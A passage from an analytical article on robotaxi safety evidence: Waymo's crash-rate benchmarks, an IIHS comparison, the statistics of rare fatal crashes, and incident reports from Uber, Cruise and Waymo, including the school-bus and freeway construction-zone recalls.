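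Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, so the comparison does not cover snowy conditions for either human drivers or robotaxis.

### An independent check

In July 2026, three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published their own comparison as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They took the opposite approach to unreported crashes, leaving the human figures unchanged and removing the robotaxi crashes too minor for a person to report. For each of 736 crashes involving several companies' robotaxis, they read the company's description and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police. They put 22% in the "yes" or "maybe" groups and used both groups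 in the comparison.

Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% range 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage, and their judgements about the descriptions were subjective. But they reached nearly the same injury figure as Waymo by a different method, so Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is unlikely to have produced the result.

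The two studies agree less well about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues give a human injury crash rate of 1.27 per million miles and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without it, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.6, and the two studies' figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost match. The rest of the San Francisco gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city itself and weighted its benchmark towards the districts where it drove.

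Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets where its vehicles drive. Even compared with the lower human crash rate, its vehicles had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, although that figure is based on five crashes. So the choice of benchmark doesn't change whether Waymo's vehicles or human drivers are safer, but it can greatly change the size of the difference. The confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty because they account only for chance.

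Fifty million miles was also too few to give informative results for some types of crash. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with cyclists, 19% more than expected at the human rate, but the range ran from 62% fewer to more than three times as many. The result for Austin was also uninformative, with two crashes in 555,000 miles, 3% above the human rate. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's injury crash rate there was 84% below its benchmark.

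### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a human-level death rate, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on tucson.com, found one death in the federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell, and another car then hit him. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

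These distances are based on the national death rate, which is a poor match for city streets. The crash counts of Teoh and colleagues give a closer rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers off the freeways in the same urban areas. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one, a fleet would need about 215 million miles if it had one fatal crash and about 286 million if it had two. Waymo's mileage would therefore be enough with one fatal crash but not with two.

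Even the favourable result, one fatal crash in 271 million miles, would show only that the rate was at least about a fifth below the human rate. The earlier record is weaker evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 33% chance of having none.

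The best evidence about deaths is therefore the record for serious injuries and deaths together. Waymo has a good reason to combine them. If the category left out deaths, a vehicle that had few serious crashes but killed people in most of them would look safe. The fleet had three crashes in this category where human drivers would have had 58, which is strong evidence that it avoids the usual causes of severe harm. This is weaker evidence about deaths alone, since a robotaxi's rare severe crashes might be deadlier than a human driver's.

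Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with a simulated version of its vehicle. The simulated vehicle avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about speeding, drunk driving and distraction. But the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had, so a vehicle that could not detect steel cables would still do well if none of those crashes involved a cable.

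*High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* gives fatal crash rates for human drivers in 50 American urban areas, for future comparison with real crashes.

### A road type with 2% of the miles

A good fleet average can hide a bad record on one kind of road, just as it can hide a bad record in rain at night. Suppose a fleet has driven 170 million miles, 2% of them on unlit roads at the edge of the city. Suppose also, for simplicity, that human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles on every kind of road, while the robotaxis have 0.01 on ordinary streets and 0.6 on unlit roads, three times the human rate.

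| | Ordinary streets | Unlit roads | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 166.6 million | 3.4 million | 170 million |
| Serious crashes expected from human drivers | 33.3 | 0.7 | 34 |
| Serious crashes expected from the robotaxis | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Robotaxis compared with human drivers | 95% fewer | Three times as many | 89% fewer |

An 89% reduction would look impressive. Analyzing the unlit roads separately would be of limited help, because 3.4 million miles are too few to judge safety there. The robotaxis have a 40% chance of having had at most one serious crash on those roads, and vehicles exactly as safe as human drivers would have an 85% chance of the same record, so it would not reliably distinguish the two. Even with no crashes, the upper bound on the robotaxis' rate would be 0.88 per million miles, more than four times the human rate.

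To bring that bound down to the human rate, the company would need 15 million miles on unlit roads without a serious crash. If those roads stayed at 2% of its driving, the whole fleet would have to cover 750 million miles. Sending more vehicles there would be quicker, but it would expose more people to the danger before anyone has measured it.

Freeways are the closest real case to this one. Waymo opened them to passengers in late 2025, then paused the service in May 2026 over problems near roadworks. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, because it has driven few freeway miles. The comparison by Teoh and colleagues ends in 2024, before the service included freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives human crash rates for freeways, which can be compared with Waymo's once it has driven enough miles there. Until then, Waymo's 95% reduction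 is not evidence about freeway safety.

New cities raise the same problem. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from both the comparison and the total for all cities because it had driven too little there. Excluding them was statistically sound, but it means the published average never includes the newest parts of the domain. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in more than ten American cities, while the hub covers five urban areas.

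The comparison has since been extended to Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its vehicles drove there, and that its vehicles had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of that result. By June 2026, the expected number had risen to about 1.9 and the chance had fallen to 15%. The hub shows this as a 100% reduction, but it could still be luck. Luck cannot explain the difference in Atlanta crashes causing injuries of any severity, of which Waymo's vehicles had about 7 and human drivers would have had about 55.

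### Which drivers, which software and how many passengers

Some critics think that comparing robotaxis with the average human driver sets too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe", but they consider the average a legitimate baseline. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that now takes place. It would also like to compare its vehicles with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.

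Infobae reports a related objection that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because robotaxis are new cars with costly sensors and the human average includes old ones. Insurance claims allow a partial test of this. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models with modern driver assistance. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

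Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software. The company replies that separate figures for each version would rest on too few miles, and that most of the total miles were driven with recent versions because the fleet has grown so fast. Its successive editions support this. In the edition for the period to March 2026, the fleet had driven about 221 million miles and had 94% fewer serious crashes than expected, or 47 fewer, which implies three crashes. The June edition also implies three, so the fleet had driven another 51 million miles without adding a serious crash to the count. People would have had about eight over that distance. Police reports still to come could change the count. The result is good evidence about the software of spring 2026, but not about later updates.

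Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers their injury rate without any improvement in the driving. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside the vehicle, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seats. Airbag crashes and injury crashes are both down by 82%, so empty seats probably account for only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

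According to Infobae, Koopman considers such dashboards public relations material that can play down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. The crash count does not include cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it, but Waymo does count crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi stopped in the road.

### Other operators

Crash counts are available for companies other than Waymo, but most comparisons also need mileage. Of the 159 robotaxi crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting to the police, Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. Some of these crashes happened with a human supervisor on board. Without mileage, we can't tell whether Zoox's ten crashes came from a very safe fleet that drove a long way or a dangerous one that drove very little. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and all but Waymo release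 little or none.

California's regulators collect some mileage data, which allowed an early comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for Waymo, Cruise and human Uber drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human drivers' over about one million driverless miles, while Cruise's was much higher than theirs over about 750,000. The rates covered crashes of all kinds, most of them minor, and both records were far too short to support a conclusion about serious crashes. But the two companies had very different results even though both had permits for driverless service in the same city, so Waymo's record is no evidence about another company's vehicles.

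*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can be done for every company that reports to NHTSA. The mix cannot show whether a fleet is safe. In Waymo's comparison, front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 48% of Waymo's own. Waymo still has about half as many of these crashes as human drivers would, and they make up a larger share only because its other injury crashes are even further below the human level.

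Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Mileage by place would still leave out the conditions in which the vehicles drove. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, but nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate on wet roads without knowing how many miles its vehicles drove on them.

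## Incident reports from Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Crash records show how often a fleet crashes, but rarely why, and they leave out dangerous driving that hurt nobody. Accident investigations, recall filings and regulators' orders provide some of this missing information. A robotaxi recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a fleet has a safety defect. The company usually fixes the defect with new software.

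Brewery foam and sagging cables stand for hazards that nobody thought of. Most of the reported incidents involved familiar conditions.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety operator to sit behind the wheel and watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

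| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar tracked her, while her classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's lane and too close to steer around; a one-second delay began |
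| 0.2 | The delay ended; the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The sensors detected her in good time. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

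Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this was a known condition. Arizona did not require Uber to declare an ODD, and Uber had not published one. The NTSB recorded that the car drove itself only on routes mapped in advance, and it was on its second lap of such a route that night. As far as an outsider can tell, the car was inside its intended domain when it met a situation it could not handle.

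The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay in emergencies and left the Volvo's braking switched on. These changes improved the system without changing its operational design domain.

### Cruise in San Francisco

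On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published it in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The vehicle was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision but to pull out of traffic after a side impact. A side camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not identify or track them as part of a person. The vehicle finally stopped because the software treated a slipping wheel as a mechanical fault.

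The software detected the collision but misclassified it, so the vehicle pulled over as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and this safety fallback added to her injuries.

Cruise's engineers had foreseen collisions and written a response for each type, but they had apparently not prepared for a person trapped under the vehicle after another car had thrown her there. The accident was a rare combination of familiar elements. The California DMV published only a summary of Cruise's ODD, but the accident happened on a city-centre street on a dry night, which was ordinary for its service. The vehicle had again met a situation it could not handle in conditions its developer meant it to handle.

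In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of having had at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 39%. A clean record was therefore more likely than not, and would have been little evidence about whether the cars had this defect.

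Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay put after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's written domain

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a public filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes the company's domain. It covers every type of road within a mapped area, including freeways, at all speed limits and all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. The commission approved the accompanying passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

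This is close to a permissive definition with a single exclusion. It has no line about roadworks, floods, school buses or traffic lights without power, so all of these are inside the domain.

Waymo also reserves the right to restrict some or all of its vehicles at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. Its recall filings refer to an "approved scope of operation", which seems to mean the domain as narrowed by these restrictions. Waymo can change this scope within hours and does not publish it, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a vehicle was within it on a given day. Waymo's domains for Texas and Arizona, where several of the incidents took place, are not public in the same detail.

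### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo vehicles stalled in the streets and added to the gridlock. According to the local news site SFist, Waymo explained that the vehicles had all sent requests to remote staff at once to confirm how to proceed, and the staff could not keep up. Waymo said at the time that its software treats an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day.

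Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and written a procedure for them. The procedure worked for one vehicle at one junction, but it relied on a shared team of people, and hundreds of vehicles needed that team within the same few hours. The fleet was inside its intended domain but beyond its capability, which depended partly on how many vehicles the control room could help at once.

Thousands of separate tests at unlit junctions would not have revealed this problem, because staff would have been free to answer during each one. Calculations that treat miles as independent miss it for the same reason. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross more junctions without asking staff. As in Tempe, the developer changed the system and kept the same domain.

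### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, according to SFist.

Floods were a known condition, since the software already had a category for water that a vehicle might not be able to cross, but on faster roads the vehicle might only slow down instead of stopping. A better camera or novelty detector would not have helped, because the vehicle detected the hazard and then responded wrongly. SFist suggests that Waymo was probably overcorrecting for earlier software that stopped vehicles in traffic over small puddles. Its only evidence is a video, but the trade-off is real, because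 a vehicle that stops for smaller amounts of water is less likely to drive into a flood but blocks the road more often.

Waymo narrowed the domain the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a vehicle was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In the terms of Gyllenhammar and colleagues, it checked some conditions before the trip and fixed others in advance. Neither step requires the vehicle to judge the water's depth, so Waymo could act before repairing the software. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and continued to work on the permanent repair. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*) that the company had found "an area of improvement" on higher-speed roads.

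The new restriction applied to places and times with a high risk of flooding, so it relied on predicting where floods would occur, and some streets flood unexpectedly. The restriction apparently did not keep all of Waymo's vehicles out of the water. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

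Before 20 April, a vehicle in deep water was probably inside its intended domain but beyond its capability. It would now be outside its intended domain as well if it were on a road that Waymo has since excluded.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles began driving on too early after stopping for school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed its vehicles to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting robotaxi was blocking the bus, and moved the robotaxi out of the way.

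The feature for priority vehicles had existed in earlier software without causing this behaviour, so the miles driven on that software were no evidence that the new version would wait for a school bus. School buses and the duty to stop for them were already known, but nobody had anticipated the interaction between two parts of the program.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It sent a repair to the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police or school citations linked to the fault and no collisions. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* says the Austin school district reported five more violations in November and one on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved vehicles still waiting for the repair, but every vehicle had it by 1 December.

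One later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an incident in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The November repair addressed a false calculation about blocking the bus, so it could not prevent a wrong answer from a person.

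On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the whole fleet had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

That reply deserves some weight. Twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November is about one every four days. At that rate, there would have been about 35 across April, May and the autumn term up to 9 November, so their absence is hard to explain by luck. The summer provides almost no evidence because few school buses run in the holidays. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and issues one, so the absence of citations doesn't show that there were no violations.

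### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first reported incidents involving closed roads came five months later. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its fleet better information about closures.

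On 18 May, seven vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, may have given more priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A map can show planned closures, so better information about them was a sensible response to the Phoenix cases, but it did not remove the fault that led vehicles through a line of cones.

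Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) describes the freeway restriction as an interim remedy that narrowed the scope of operations. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo released new software meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the vehicle whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that had entered a zone.

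Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, before all its vehicles had the new software. Public freeway rides returned in late July, first in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo added freeways in Austin in September.

The incursions then resumed, with eleven vehicles entering closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 5 November, three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the vehicle to slow it down.

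The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The DMV called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. On the day of the ban, Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

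Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and that it had paused the other markets to evaluate its performance. According to Potter, it also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were few for a fleet making over half a million trips a week, but the same kind of failure had occurred in two states, before and after a repair, which points to a lasting weakness in the system.

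On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced that recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

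### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

Waymo has narrowed its domain after floods and after its vehicles drove into construction zones, and California has now ordered such a restriction. Narrowing a domain is attractive because a company can stop exposing people to a hazard within hours, before it knows why the vehicle failed.

Whether the restriction works depends on how easily the company can identify the places it excludes. A route planner can leave out freeways because they are permanent and appear on every map. Lane closures can start or end overnight, so avoiding them requires either a complete, current list of closures or vehicles that recognise cones, which the company's vehicles had failed to do.

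According to Infobae, Waymo changed its operating scope on 6 November to reduce its vehicles' exposure to freeway closures, but three of the eleven incursions happened on 9 November. The DMV's published reasons mention three vehicles on 5 November and nothing on the 9th, so one of the dates may be wrong. If Infobae is right, the partial restriction failed within three days. Vehicles need only a map to comply with the complete restriction that followed.

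A complete restriction also has drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change the routes, length and price of trips. Vehicles that would have used a freeway take city streets instead, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody has published an estimate of how many injuries this change in routes adds or prevents.

### A clean stretch as evidence for a repair

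After each freeway restriction, Waymo had to decide when driving could safely resume and expand. Its recall filing contains no test results, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence it had when it resumed on 25 June. By September, it had also gone a summer with no known new incursions. Treating those weeks as a sign that the repair had worked is a weak inductive argument.

The 13 incursions in April and May fell on only three days. Since the vehicles share their software, these count as three occasions. Three occasions in the roughly 27 weeks between mid-November and 18 May is one every nine weeks. From 25 June to the end of September is 14 weeks, in which an unrepaired fleet could expect about 1.6 occasions:

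e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.2

If the repair had done nothing, the chance of a summer without incidents would still have been about one in five. To claim with 95% confidence that the incident rate had fallen, Waymo would have had to go about 27 weeks without an incident, until the end of December.

The calculation is rough because it rests on only three occasions and ignores changes in the amount of freeway driving, which Waymo had restricted for part of the spring and restored city by city in the summer. It also ignores the possibility that the repair helped with some closures but not others. Still, it shows why a few good months could not establish whether the repair had worked.

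| Date of change | What Waymo changed | Next reported incursion |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Temporary restriction; better awareness of closures | 18 May, four weeks later |
| From 16 June | New software; more remote help | October or later, at least 14 weeks after driving resumed |
| 6 November | Narrower scope, according to Infobae | 9 November, three days later |

The clean stretch after the school-bus repair is stronger evidence, because citations had come every few days and incursions only every couple of months.

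### How much was unknown

These incidents give only limited support to the view, common among engineers and commentators, that unknown unknowns cause such failures. Uber's software had a class for pedestrians, and Waymo's had one for deep water. The school-bus fault arose from a feature written with school buses in mind. The ISO taxonomy lists construction zones, and ramp-closure signs and cones are meant to be recognised. A longer list of driving conditions would have prevented none of these failures, because the relevant conditions would already have been on it.

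The companies had identified the conditions but had not made their vehicles respond to them correctly every time. In the Tempe, flood and freeway cases, the software had to weigh one danger against another, such as a false alarm against a real one, and ranked them wrongly. Developers can test for such errors before release because they know which scenes to build. For example, they can put cones across a test track and place a competing hazard beside them.

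A defender of the "unknown unknowns" explanation can fairly reply that known conditions interacted in ways nobody had anticipated. In August 2025, no engineer had written down that the new prediction method would make the robotaxi give way to a bus by driving past it. Madala and Do would count that as unknown to the engineers, even though every component was their own. The Cruise collision also supports this reply because it combined familiar events in a rare way, as does the blackout, which made one familiar event happen hundreds of times.

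If the failures come from conditions missing from the list, a company should collect more driving data and look for surprises. If they come from known parts interacting, it should test each software release against the hard situations it already knows, at the scale of a whole fleet. The Waymo cases mostly suggest a need for this testing.

### The limits of case reports

A single incident can refute a general claim. The incident on 18 May showed that Waymo's vehicles do not always keep out of closed lanes. But we cannot calculate a failure rate from a case report, because it does not include the occasions when the vehicle behaved well.

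Eleven Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. The failure rate depends on how many closures the fleet encountered in that time, which Waymo has not published. It would be about one in 9,000 if the fleet encountered 100,000 closures, and about one in 90 if it encountered 1,000. In the January incident in Austin, NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the stopped bus, one Waymo vehicle and five driven by people. The Waymo vehicle was the only one known to have stopped first. A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would also require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

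Publicity also affects which cases become known. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that other incidents were likely. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arms, so a violation leaves evidence that would not exist for a bus without them. A video of the Interstate 280 encounter had circulated widely before California announced its ban. The same mistake on an empty road might never have been noticed outside the company.

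Much of the detail about these incidents comes from the companies themselves. Waymo wrote the explanations in its recall filings, and only Waymo holds the software and most of the recordings. A company's account can be seriously wrong. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the October 2023 collision, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Selection also weakens the finding that most of the conditions were known. Laws, cameras and news desks are set up to catch familiar violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving through cones. A robotaxi that crossed a foam-covered street without skidding would probably go unrecorded.
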